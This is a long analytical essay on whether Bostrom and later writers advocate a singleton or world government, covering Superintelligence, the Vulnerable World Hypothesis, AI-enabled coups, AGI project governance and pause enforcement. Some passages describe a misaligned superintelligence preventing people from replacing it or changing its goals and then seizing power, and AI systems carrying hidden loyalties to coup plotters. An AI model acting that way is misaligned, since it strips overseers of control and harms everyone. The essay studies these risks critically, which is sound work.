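The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not form a singleton. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike to preserve the monopoly. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under a United Nations agency and removed the great powers' veto in nuclear matters. Stalin refused because the other members could have outvoted the Soviet Union.

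Bostrom gives several reasons why human organisations hold back in such a position. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. Many people obey moral rules whatever the payoff, revolutions often disappoint those who start them, and conquest is expensive. Conspirators must also fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five can exclude the other fifteen. All hundred therefore have a reason to uphold the existing rules. An AI might have none of these restraints. More resources might always serve its goal better, and a single agent has no factions to betray it.

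Bostrom comes closest to endorsing a singleton in a passage about a hypothetical nation so far ahead of the others that it could disarm them without hurting anybody, or persuade their populations to disarm through an extremely effective propaganda campaign for global unity. If the nation intended to benefit everyone, for instance by setting up a fair and representative world government, he thinks it "not clear that there would be even a cogent moral objection" to turning its temporary lead into a permanent singleton.

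This claim is conditional, and Bostrom adds in the next paragraph that whether the outcome is desirable depends on the kind of singleton and on the alternatives. But propaganda designed by a superintelligence might bypass people's judgement, so their agreement would be poor evidence of consent. Good intentions also do not guarantee good results, as his own remark about revolutions implies, and a mistake might be permanent. A critic may fairly quote the passage as a sign of what Bostrom finds acceptable, though he does not urge anyone in it to create such a singleton.

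### The singleton as a catastrophe

For much of the book, the singleton is an AI that its makers failed to control. Its final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to maximise the number of paperclips. Once it had disposed of its opponents, it could send out self-copying probes and use much of the reachable universe for that goal. In the preface Bostrom warns that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and that "our fate would be sealed". He devotes many chapters to avoiding this kind of singleton, which counts against reading the book as a plan for one.

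Even so, Bostrom wants to avoid only singletons with bad goals. He calls it "very doubtful" whether a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers remain, would be desirable. After a chapter on such outcomes, he returns to how people could safely keep a single superintelligent AI. He also mentions an advantage of forming a singleton early. If a leading project's first digital minds were copies of careful human researchers, and the project used a six-month lead to form a singleton, the copies would have unlimited time to work out how to make more advanced AI safe. This is one reason to favor a singleton, but he does not weigh it there against the danger of giving one project control of the world.

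Bostrom illustrates the benefits of unity most vividly with the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a patient system that understood existential risk, and faced no intelligent opposition, could use it to colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. Bostrom thinks this takes very little technology, and that humanity may have had enough 20,000 years ago, with stone axes and fire. Today a wise singleton could first improve its education and collective decision-making, and postpone synthetic biology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence until it had thoroughly reviewed its options. He thinks the risks from nature are small enough to allow this delay. Humanity cannot follow this course because it is "neither a singleton nor (in the relevant sense) wise".

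The threshold describes what a wise singleton could do. Because its definition assumes wisdom, it provides no evidence that uniting the world would make anyone wise. An impatient singleton with the same technology could rush into the same dangers, and there would be no rival to survive its mistakes. Bostrom does not propose a political union in the passage, though a reader could infer that humanity lacks only two things and that such a union would supply one of them.

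### Multipolar outcomes and later routes to a singleton

Bostrom's doubts about multipolar outcomes come partly from the 2004 argument that competition could eliminate whatever makes life worthwhile. The book adds that an employer could copy an uploaded worker in a rested and loyal state, run the copy for a day, delete it and start again from the saved state. Such workers might be joyfully eager, if that made them most productive, or permanently anxious. Bostrom's only claim about the bleak possibilities is that "we do not know that it is not so".

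A multipolar world might also be temporary. Suppose two superintelligent powers emerge a few days apart and a second breakthrough then becomes possible. If research runs ten thousand times faster than it does among humans, a three-day lead equals about 82 years of human work. The threat of retaliation would also deter less, because an aggressor could restore its dead from backups. The second breakthrough would not produce a singleton this way if spies passed discoveries to the other power as quickly as researchers made them.

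Very large organisations are another route to a singleton. Today they suffer from disloyalty, office politics and the cost of supervision, but digital workers could all share one goal. Bostrom quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who points out that a state could staff its police, army and bureaucracy with billions of copies of a single loyal mind. It could use them to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

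The most political route to a singleton is a treaty. Rival powers would gain from avoiding wars, developing dangerous technology slowly and guaranteeing everyone a standard of living, but each would fear that the others might cheat. Reliable lie detection would help, although a leader could defeat it by ordering subordinates to break the treaty in secret and then erasing her own memory of the order. If a violation would benefit one party so much that it no longer cared how others responded, the parties would need an independent agency strong enough to defeat any of them. Bostrom writes that an agency able to enforce treaties on vital security interests "would in effect need to constitute a singleton". Superintelligent parties might be able to design one that served them all.

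The parties would still have to divide the gains. One that could bind itself irrevocably might announce that it would accept nothing less than 99%, leaving the others to choose between 1% and nothing. Bostrom sees no clear reason why such bargaining would delay an agreement for long, if one were possible. If not, he thinks some form of fighting might follow, which could either continue forever or end in victory for one coalition, which would also create a singleton. He pays less attention to a long armed peace, though nuclear powers have lived with one since 1949 without uniting or fighting a decisive war.

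### What the book recommends

Bostrom recommends collaboration before superintelligence arrives, and a simple model shows why. In the model, several teams race to build superintelligence, and any effort a team puts into safety slows it down. If all are equally capable, the least careful team wins, so in equilibrium no team puts any effort into safety. The race becomes more dangerous when there are more competitors. It also becomes more dangerous when teams have information about how capable the teams are, because those that know they are behind, or that the race is close, take greater risks.

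He does not assume that collaboration would lead to a singleton. After a fast takeoff, a lack of collaboration would probably leave a single winner. With collaboration, partners could advance in step so that none got a decisive advantage, or nations could build a superintelligence jointly and refuse to let the project become "anything like a supercharged United Nations". His advice might therefore make a singleton less likely, though he also thinks more coordination after the transition would generally be good.

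His clearest recommendation on who should benefit is the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only to benefit humanity as a whole, guided by ethical ideals that most people share. Individuals and organisations would first adopt it voluntarily, and states could later write it into law and treaties. A firm might promise, for example, to share all annual profits above a trillion dollars with everyone. If it made five trillion, its shareholders would keep one trillion and each of eight billion people would receive $500. States could make a similar promise about any national income above 90% of the world's total.

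The principle does not create a decision-making agency. Many firms and states could follow it, and so could a singleton. Its weakness is that a project with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise and nobody could punish it, so Bostrom values such guarantees only "insofar as the commitments could be trusted".

### AI-enabled coups

More recent work considers the danger from people who control AI as well as from AI that nobody controls. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few officials could gain exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. In its summary of the report, the research organisation Forethought names heads of AI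 projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, even in established democracies.

This work weakens one of the restraints in Bostrom's book. The hundred conspirators had to worry about betrayal because they needed one another. A leader with a loyal AI workforce needs far fewer people, so there may be no majority of sixty whose later splits would make everyone hesitate. Human leaders would then differ less from a unified AI than Bostrom supposed.

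A coup in one country would leave other states in place, so it would create a singleton only if that country already had a decisive strategic advantage or gained one afterwards. Fear of catastrophe leads Davidson and colleagues to argue for spreading power out, and the remedies they recommend would make this outcome less likely. They want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties, and they want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

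### One AI project or several

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) consider merging Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can. A single project would give thieves fewer targets and end the race between Western companies. Its effect on the race with China is uncertain, because a larger American lead might reduce the pressure to hurry or push China to speed up. They tentatively conclude that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power. A merged project would not create a singleton while China and other states could resist it.

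Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a path similar to Bostrom's, but one that leaves a human board in control. If developers can make AGI do what they intend, the board of the first project will by default decide whom the system obeys. If the system then improves fast enough, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would make it a de facto world government, free to decide whether to hand power back. It would be a singleton under Bostrom's definition even if nobody had voted for one.

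The likelihood of a singleton depends partly on who runs the AI project. A private company is the least likely to form one, because its own government has far more force and can step in. Other countries can restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding equipment for making chips. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain. Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition, because its members could oppose any one government that turned authoritarian.

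For the same reason, Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over a global democracy. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also favours temporary rules, fixed and weighted votes, and credible promises to respect the sovereignty of countries outside the coalition. It argues only that the prospect of a world government makes these features more desirable. On the five-step scale, it is giving pro tanto reasons about how to run a project that might become a singleton, not recommending that anyone create one.

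Forethought's companion piece, *An international project to develop AGI*, goes further and includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that several governments set up to run communications satellites. Nine founding countries would build AGI together, and members would need permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ computing operations. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders would together hold 15%, with the rest reserved for other countries and investors. The parties would renegotiate the terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

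The author wants at least a short monopoly on AGI but does not want any one country to control superintelligence. With 52% of the votes, though, the United States could win every ordinary decision alone and block any major one, which would need two-thirds. The founders together would have 67%, so the United States would need few allies outside that group. To offset this, the proposal gives every founder access to switches that shut down the data centres and divides the encrypted model among the founders.

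The project as drafted would not be a singleton, because its members would keep their armies, taxes and borders. It could become one after a large enough leap in capability. The promises to renegotiate and respect sovereignty would then depend on whether the switches still worked. The author tentatively recommended the plan but has since grown more hesitant, partly because the leap may be smaller than expected.

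### Bostrom's open global investment model

In the later *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that one or more companies with shareholders from around the world should develop AGI. The companies would have stronger corporate governance and some protection against expropriation, and would work within safety rules set by a government. States could add international agreements where desirable and feasible. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with very high conviction. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, he considers it robust because it relies on property rights tested in practice rather than on newly designed institutions.

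The model would not create a singleton, since the companies would answer to a government and other governments would remain independent. That is hard to reconcile with the charge that Bostrom wants a world state. But a version with a single company could still end in a singleton after a fast takeoff, and wide shareholding would then offer little protection. Forethought objected in a 2026 note that corporate governance was not designed to control political power, and that a chief executive might start to ignore the board.

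### Whether a worldwide pause needs a world government

Some opponents of an AI pause direct the charge usually made against Bostrom at people who want to stop AI, because they think enforcing a pause would require something like a world government. Matthew Barnett (2023) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a temporary pause would tend to become permanent, because nobody knows how to strictly prove that a new system is safe. *AI pause will likely backfire* concludes that the global institutions needed for enforcement would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny".

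Enforcement would probably become harder over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a system that once took 10²⁷ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²² after ten years. Inspectors would then have to find training runs 59,000 times smaller. A ban on research would slow those improvements, but inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as chips. Voluntary restraint also has problems. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, or whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead.

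These difficulties do not show that every pause needs a singleton. States have limited the spread of nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections without a world government, though bomb materials are easier to track than software. An agency that inspected data centres and reported violations would have no control over taxation or territory, and could not override a great power. An agency that had to defeat any state that refused to comply would resemble the treaty enforcer that Bostrom says would in effect be a singleton. A short pause among the few countries able to build the most advanced AI is closer to the inspection agency, while a permanent ban on everyone is closer to the enforcer.

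Governments can also prepare for a pause without imposing one. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) warns that they may lose the ability to restrain AI without knowing when this happens, and recommends relatively cheap measures now to preserve it. These measures would leave every state independent, but a government that later used them would still have to deal with any rivals that refused to stop.

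## The Vulnerable World Hypothesis: a reason for stronger global governance

Critics who accuse Bostrom of advocating world government, including Thiel, most often cite *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his 2019 paper in *Global Policy*. The paper covers much more than AI. Bostrom asks what would happen if somebody invented a technology too dangerous for a world of independent states, and he sees that possibility as a reason to want an authority that could compel any state. He leaves open whether the reasons against such an authority are stronger.

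### The urn and the semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and a ball cannot be put back once drawn. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than care. Nuclear bombs, for example, need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, a few hundred vengeful or deluded people could each have destroyed a city.

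His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities with which civilization will very probably be devastated, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which he thinks describes the present world, has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
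- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity that died in both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but far short of extinction. He chose this threshold to identify disasters bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

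A technology could devastate the world by making mass destruction easy for individuals, as in the glass-and-battery case. It could also give powerful states a motive to attack, tempt billions of people into acts that each do a little damage, or carry a risk that nobody notices until an accident happens. Global governance matters most where the danger comes from states, and Bostrom argues for it by ruling out other remedies. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Friendlier relations between governments would help a good deal, since a nuclear standoff would be less alarming between countries as friendly as Finland and Sweden, but he doubts that anyone can produce such feelings on demand. Better policing inside each country would not restrain the government that runs the police,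 and it may make wars worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

### Safe first strike

Bostrom takes his main example of dangerous incentives from the Cold War. Until the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned towards striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. Both superpowers then acquired weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate, especially submarine-launched missiles, which made a first strike much less attractive. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody can detect a launch in time to fire back. In that world, whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed, while the other side loses everything.

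Invented numbers show why this could start a war that neither side wants. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each of two states, striking first is worth 6, and suffering the other's strike is worth 0. If a state believes that its rival will strike with probability *p*, waiting is worth

10 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 10(1 − *p*)

and striking is worth 6. The two are equal when *p* is 0.4, so the state strikes once it puts the chance of an attack above 40%. Both states prefer peace, and if each trusted the other enough they would keep it.

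Fear of the other side's fear can push them over the threshold. Suppose one state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is an aggressor who will attack regardless. That alone would not make it strike. But it also thinks that if the rival is peaceful, there is a 35% chance that the rival has come to distrust it enough to strike. Its estimate of an attack is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.415

and it strikes first, although it may be facing another peaceful state that was making the same calculation. Submarines prevented this during the Cold War by making a first strike less attractive. If retaliation cuts the value of striking first from 6 to 1, a state attacks only when it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 90%. So a new defensive technology can sometimes do what Bostrom wants from an institution.

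Opinions differ on how often real states would fail this test. In his notes, Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but also cites the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was always very low. He quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the navy knew the number and exact location of the Soviet submarines. If the commander was right, part of the imagined scenario was real for a while, and the United States still did not attack. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, but it suggests that leaders need more than a tempting opportunity before they start a nuclear war.

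### What inspection and force would change

Bostrom writes that with effective global governance "the solution becomes trivial". The global authority would forbid all states to use the technology destructively. In the nuclear case, it would order them to dismantle their weapons and conduct inspections as intrusive as necessary to ensure that nobody rebuilds them. Alternatively, the authority could keep its own nuclear arsenal to deter states from rearming.

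Inspection and force do different things in the example. Suppose that a state puts the chance of a rival's attack at 50%, which is enough to make it strike, and that inspectors then search the rival's territory. They would find real preparations four times in five, and they never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is preparing an attack falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

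Waiting is now worth about 8.3 and striking is still worth only 6, so the state waits. The inspectors needed only access, not power over anybody. Inspection without force can reassure peaceful states in this way, but it cannot stop an aggressor. If the inspectors had found preparations, the state would have been certain of an attack and would have struck at once if it could.

It also fails when aggression pays. Bostrom imagines a world in which states gain economically from a nuclear attack, for instance because new manufacturing methods have made raw materials much more valuable. If striking first is worth 12 and peace still 10, each state attacks even when it is sure that the other will not, and no amount of reassurance helps. Now add an authority that detects and defeats 80% of attempted strikes and leaves the offender with only 2. An attempt is worth

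0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4

while waiting is worth at least 8, because even a rival that is certain to try will succeed only one time in five. Restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other side does, as long as the authority defeats more than 60% of attempts.

The calculation shows why states would obey the authority, but it gives no reason to expect the authority to use its power well. An institution strong enough to defeat any state, perhaps with the only nuclear weapons on Earth, would not need to fear a rival's strike, and no higher body would inspect it.

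### How much power the authority would need

The authority Bostrom has in mind would prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the development of potential black balls and deal with the worst environmental problems. It need not make states cooperate on anything else, so they could keep their own taxes, schools and courts. The authority could therefore fall well short of the world government that Falk described, with its global legislature and complete disarmament.

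Within that task, though, it would have to overrule any state on the matters states guard most closely. It would be a singleton by the standard Bostrom set for treaty enforcers in *Superintelligence*. He uses a different phrase, "unipolar world order", in the abstract of the 2019 paper.

In some cases the authority would also have to intervene inside countries. If a single person with ordinary materials could start a pandemic that killed billions, any government that failed to watch its citizens closely enough to prevent this would endanger everybody else. Bostrom writes that it "would be unacceptable if even a single state" failed in this way. He includes states that refuse because they value personal freedom too highly or because their constitutions protect privacy, and compares them to failed states that shelter pirates and terrorists. The passage applies only to a world in which such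 a weapon exists, but in that world the authority would be compelling free countries to give up a freedom their citizens had chosen to protect. It would likewise compel every state to cut its emissions if global warming were far worse than it is.

### What the paper says for and against the charge

Bostrom writes that the protection offered by comprehensive surveillance and global governance is "a considerable reason in favor of bringing about those conditions", which is the sentence critics have most reason to quote. He adds that the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. On the next page, after listing dangers of surveillance and world government, he states that he "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He repeats both points in his conclusion, where he calls the reason pro tanto and says that he has not settled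 whether surveillance and global governance would be desirable all things considered.

Those statements are consistent and fairly clear. On the five-step scale they amount to a pro tanto reason, one step short of a recommendation. A critic who quotes only the first half misreports him, but reporting only the disclaimers hides how close he comes to a recommendation.

How strong this reason is depends on what a reader cares about. Suppose that without a global authority the chance of devastation is 50%, and that the authority removes this risk but adds a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. The exchange is worthwhile only if the tyranny would be less than ten times as bad as the devastation. Someone concerned mainly with people alive today might accept it, but it would probably not appeal to someone concerned mainly with the long-term future, since humanity could recover from losing 15% of its members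 and might never escape the tyranny. Bostrom also mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. The case for the authority is much better in that version because both outcomes are permanent, but fewer technologies would be dangerous enough to make it true.

Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one state became so dominant that it could impose a solution on the rest of the world in a dire emergency. He also says that the required capacity need not work by fully legitimate means. In context, he is separating what the hypothesis requires from what people might want for other reasons, such as fairness or consent, which he acknowledges. But his conclusion again allows for dominance by one state, since the pro tanto reason favours a regime capable of decisive action, "whether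 based on unilateral hegemonic strength or powerful multilateral institutions". His argument therefore supports an empire as much as a treaty organisation, and grounds for preferring one to the other have to come from elsewhere.

The superpower route also has its own problem, because the rise of the dominant power could cause the war that its dominance was supposed to prevent. On the earlier numbers, if a state expects peace to end with a rival ruling the world and values life under that rival at 5, it does better to strike now for 6, even if it is certain that the rival will never attack. Bostrom gave a similar warning in 2005 about imposing a singleton on strong rivals, but he does not repeat it here.

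Bostrom's argument about timing gives the charge its best support, because it turns a remote possibility into a reason to act now. He argues that waiting until somebody discovers a black ball before creating a global authority may not work. Throughout the Cold War everyone accepted that nuclear war was possible, and the arms race cost more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments need time to explain a plan, answer objections, negotiate and build institutions, and one country may change its mind just as another finally agrees. The time between seeing a danger and needing protection from it could be very short. The world could even need protection before it recognizes the danger, if people deny it or if nobody can explain it without spreading the dangerous knowledge.

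However, Bostrom notes in a footnote that states did deal successfully with the depletion of the ozone layer. Starting early also has a downside that his argument leaves out. If a global authority ran a 0.1% risk each year of being taken over by a tyrant, creating it 50 years before anyone needed it would add a risk of about 5%. Bostrom discusses the downside of building early for surveillance, warning of "turnkey totalitarianism", but he does not weigh it for a global authority.

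Bostrom's practical advice is much milder. He writes that it might be prudent to begin with "partial solutions and low-hanging fruits", such as tracking dangerous biological materials, checking the backgrounds of workers in certain laboratories, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening the treaty against biological weapons. None of these requires an authority above states. He adds that such protection would be limited and perhaps temporary, and that anyone able to influence policing or global governance should bear in mind that fundamental change "may be the only way" to gain general protection.

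In the box of policy implications at the front of the paper, Bostrom explicitly recommends using peaceful periods to create better ways of settling disputes between countries. But these could be anything from better arbitration to an authority with an army.

### Whether the paper can stay neutral in effect

Bostrom says "almost nothing" about the downsides of stronger governance because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that those downsides are weak. He also writes that taking the new reason into account should make people's evaluation of stronger governance more favourable than it would otherwise have been.

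That last step holds only if the search for new reasons was even-handed. Someone who knows the familiar arguments on both sides and then reads a long paper with a new argument for stronger governance will move towards that view, even if equally good new arguments against it could have been found. Hanson made this objection in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his 2018 response to a draft. He wrote that it was fine for Bostrom to look for unappreciated advantages of governance, but that somebody should look for unappreciated disadvantages too. The defence that the downsides are well known does not answer this objection, because it covers only the downsides people already recognise.

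Bostrom's disclaimers seem not to have worked as he intended, since even friendly readers who had read the paper closely attributed its policies to him. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis seriously and praised Bostrom for raising the question without claiming to know the answer, yet called the combination of policing and global governance "Bostrom's proposal". The astronomer Milan Ćirković also admired the paper. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply for the same journal, he offered his own ideas as additions to "Bostrom's policy framework".

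These are only two readers, and neither was a government official, but the placement of the material helps explain their reading. A busy reader sees the policy box first, and the box includes the need for worldwide surveillance but not Bostrom's statement that he has reached no overall judgement. He could have avoided much of the trouble by including it there.

### Would a global authority make humanity safer?

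The most direct attack on Bostrom's argument is that his remedy fails by his own standard. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a global government with the powers Bostrom describes would probably raise existential risk. He sets aside the loss of freedom and other ordinary objections, because people who worry about extinction may think almost any such loss is worth accepting.

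Tabarrok argues that a world government could prevent disasters only while it stayed in power, so it would have a reason to crush dissent and find scapegoats for its failures. It would also have a reason to hold back harmless inventions, since economic change creates new groups that demand a share of power, as merchants and industrialists did in feudal Europe. Governments have caused many of the deadliest events in history by killing or starving people within their own borders, and everyone would live within the borders of a world government.

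He then argues that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Many countries subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming, though no foreign rival forces them to, because the benefits go to small, organised groups while everybody bears the costs. A world government could spread such costs over billions more people, and voters would find it even harder to supervise. It would also want the most destructive weapons for itself, partly to bring reluctant states under its rule. Bostrom's suggestion of keeping a nuclear arsenal supports this point. Tabarrok also notes that civil wars have been among the deadliest conflicts, so the danger of war would remain even without international borders.

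Several commenters replied that the essay misstated Bostrom's position. They said he had not claimed that the hypothesis was true, that a small chance of its truth justified watching and controlling everyone, or that global surveillance would cure every danger. One of them objected to Tabarrok's use of the remark that effective governance makes the solution trivial. This commenter argued that a solution can be trivial for a government that wants it, but that Bostrom had not said every government would want it. The same commenter thought strong controls might be needed only for a dangerous period.

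Tabarrok conceded that he had been careless in places but pointed out that his essay had described Bostrom's case as pro tanto. He also cited the policy box, where Bostrom says that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need worldwide surveillance. He replied that temporary controls are temporary only if somebody can reliably take the power back. Even one commenter who defended Bostrom thought he should have been clearer, since so many people had misunderstood him.

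The commenters were right about the attribution, but their reply doesn't answer most of Tabarrok's objection. Without the exaggerated sentences, he can still ask whether the authority would reduce the risk it is meant to reduce. If it would not, people worried about existential risk have no reason on balance to want it, however dangerous the urn is. Bostrom allows for this in a footnote, where he calls it "theoretically possible" that either remedy would increase the world's total vulnerability to a black ball, for instance because powerful leaders might make more foolish decisions. He doesn't say how likely he thinks this is.

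Tabarrok doesn't give enough support for his "probably." His examples show how states behave when they have rivals, and some of the worst massacres took place during wars or in preparation for them. Nobody has observed a world without rival states, which could be less brutal, or more brutal if nobody could intervene. The incentives he cites are plausible, but they would be weaker in a federation with a small inspectorate and a divided command than in the total police state he mostly describes.

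He would prefer faster innovation, which might produce an antidote such as a vaccine soon after each new danger appears, or before it. One of the commenters also pointed out that a defence must be installed after it is discovered, and that an attacker may need to succeed only once while the defence must work everywhere. The plan also suits pathogens better than rival armies. The antidote to a safe first strike would be something like a new kind of submarine, and there is no guarantee that anyone could build it.

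### Less drastic responses

Hanson doubts the method of arguing from extreme scenarios more than he doubts the remedy of stronger governance. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he worries that extreme, unlikely scenarios make bad policy in the same way. For every such scenario that supports more governance, somebody can construct another that supports less, and nobody knows how to weigh the two. He adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gives the official response to fears about nanotechnology as a case worth studying. He advises making governance work better, so that people can have more of its benefits without all of its drawbacks. This advice is compatible with much of what Bostrom recommends in practice.

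As of 2018, Hanson had also seen no data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more harm. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the destructive power of weapons had grown enormously up to the hydrogen bomb but saw no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. This is evidence against the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, which requires only one exceptional invention. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American officer of the Second World War, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. His experience did not cover the physics on which the bomb depended.

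Nielsen finds the danger more credible than Hanson does but dislikes the remedy just as much. He calls strong policing combined with strong global governance an "extreme solution", thinks it not at all clear that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and suspects that there are other ways out. His most developed proposal for governments and markets is to make safety profitable. Markets supply too little protection because it is a public good, so he suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps including a tax on dangerous AI. Each country could adopt such a tax alone, but firms might then move to countries without one. The tax also would not restrain a government that wanted a weapon.

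Nielsen would consider the extreme solution only if the hypothesis were very likely true and a catastrophic technology were imminent. Bostrom argues against waiting that long, because there might then be no time to put the solution in place. Better foresight would narrow the disagreement. Ćirković wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that they can locate black balls before anyone draws them from the urn. With twenty years' notice of a particular danger, states could negotiate a treaty about it and would have less need for a permanent authority to guard against unknown dangers. Ćirković acknowledges that the most surprising inventions are the hardest to map, but he thinks sceptics should have to show that the task is impossible.

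Ćirković's other proposal bears on how any global authority should be designed. Bostrom treats the people who would destroy civilization whatever the consequences for themselves as a more or less fixed part of humanity. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule produces many of them, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence for a causal claim, but he also cites historians and political theorists on the cult of death in totalitarian movements. If he is right, a harsh world government would create more of the enemies it was meant to stop.

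## Ord and MacAskill: lasting safety and the question of who would enforce it

Bostrom asked what could save the world from a single disastrous invention, while Toby Ord asks in *The Precipice* how humanity could stay safe from all such dangers for as long as it exists. Ord wants international institutions with some binding powers, but he suspects that a world government in the usual sense would make things worse. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped Ord launch the effective altruism movement, worries more that one set of values will permanently dominate the future. Both suggest rules that somebody would have to enforce, but neither proposes a world state to do it.

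### Ord's plan for reaching safety

Ord's strategy for humanity has three phases. People should first reach existential security, then take their time deciding what kind of future would be best, and only then bring it about. He considers the first phase urgent because later generations can complete the other two only if humanity survives.

*What is existential security?* describes two kinds of work in the first phase. One is dealing with the dangers people already face, which Ord compares to fighting the latest fire. The other is changing norms and institutions so that new dangers seldom get out of control. He thinks of the total risk over humanity's future as a budget that each century draws on and nobody can refill. Staying within this budget may not require ever greater effort, since a good institution can reduce risk for many centuries, and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous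 new technologies to invent.

Existing institutions are very weak by this standard. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. Ord quantifies the public-good problem that Bostrom raised in 2002. Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so if its government counts only the benefits to its own citizens, it will undervalue reducing existential risk by a factor of 100, and by much more if it ignores future generations.

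Ord described a better institution in a contribution to a United Nations Development Programme report, which the Alternative Global's website reprinted in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*. The institution would need first-rate forecasters, the trust of both the public and elites in many countries, and an exceptional ability to coordinate states that bear unequal burdens. States would have to make "sacrifices in sovereignty". Ord sees too little support for this now, but he notes that the United Nations was a response to a world war and that new crises could move such an idea "quickly from unthinkable to inevitable". The Alternative Global replied that he relies too heavily on large institutions and that trust has to grow from communities up.

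Ord leaves the design open. The options in *The Precipice* range from improving minor agencies, through changing the UN Security Council, to "entirely new institutions for governing the most important world affairs". In an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, he said that it "remains to be seen" which changes would help most. He gave the modest example of officials who represent future generations, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords.

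### Ord's passage on world government

*The Precipice* discusses world government in a passage that Robin Hanson quotes, with some cuts, in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). Ord says that some important early thinkers on existential risk believed the danger required a form of world government. He calls this a slippery idea because the term has several meanings. It may mean only that nations can no longer wage war on one another, which he finds fairly unobjectionable, though out of reach for now. It may also mean a politically uniform world with a single point of control, roughly one big country. Ord finds this much more contentious and warns that it could increase overall existential risk through global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values.

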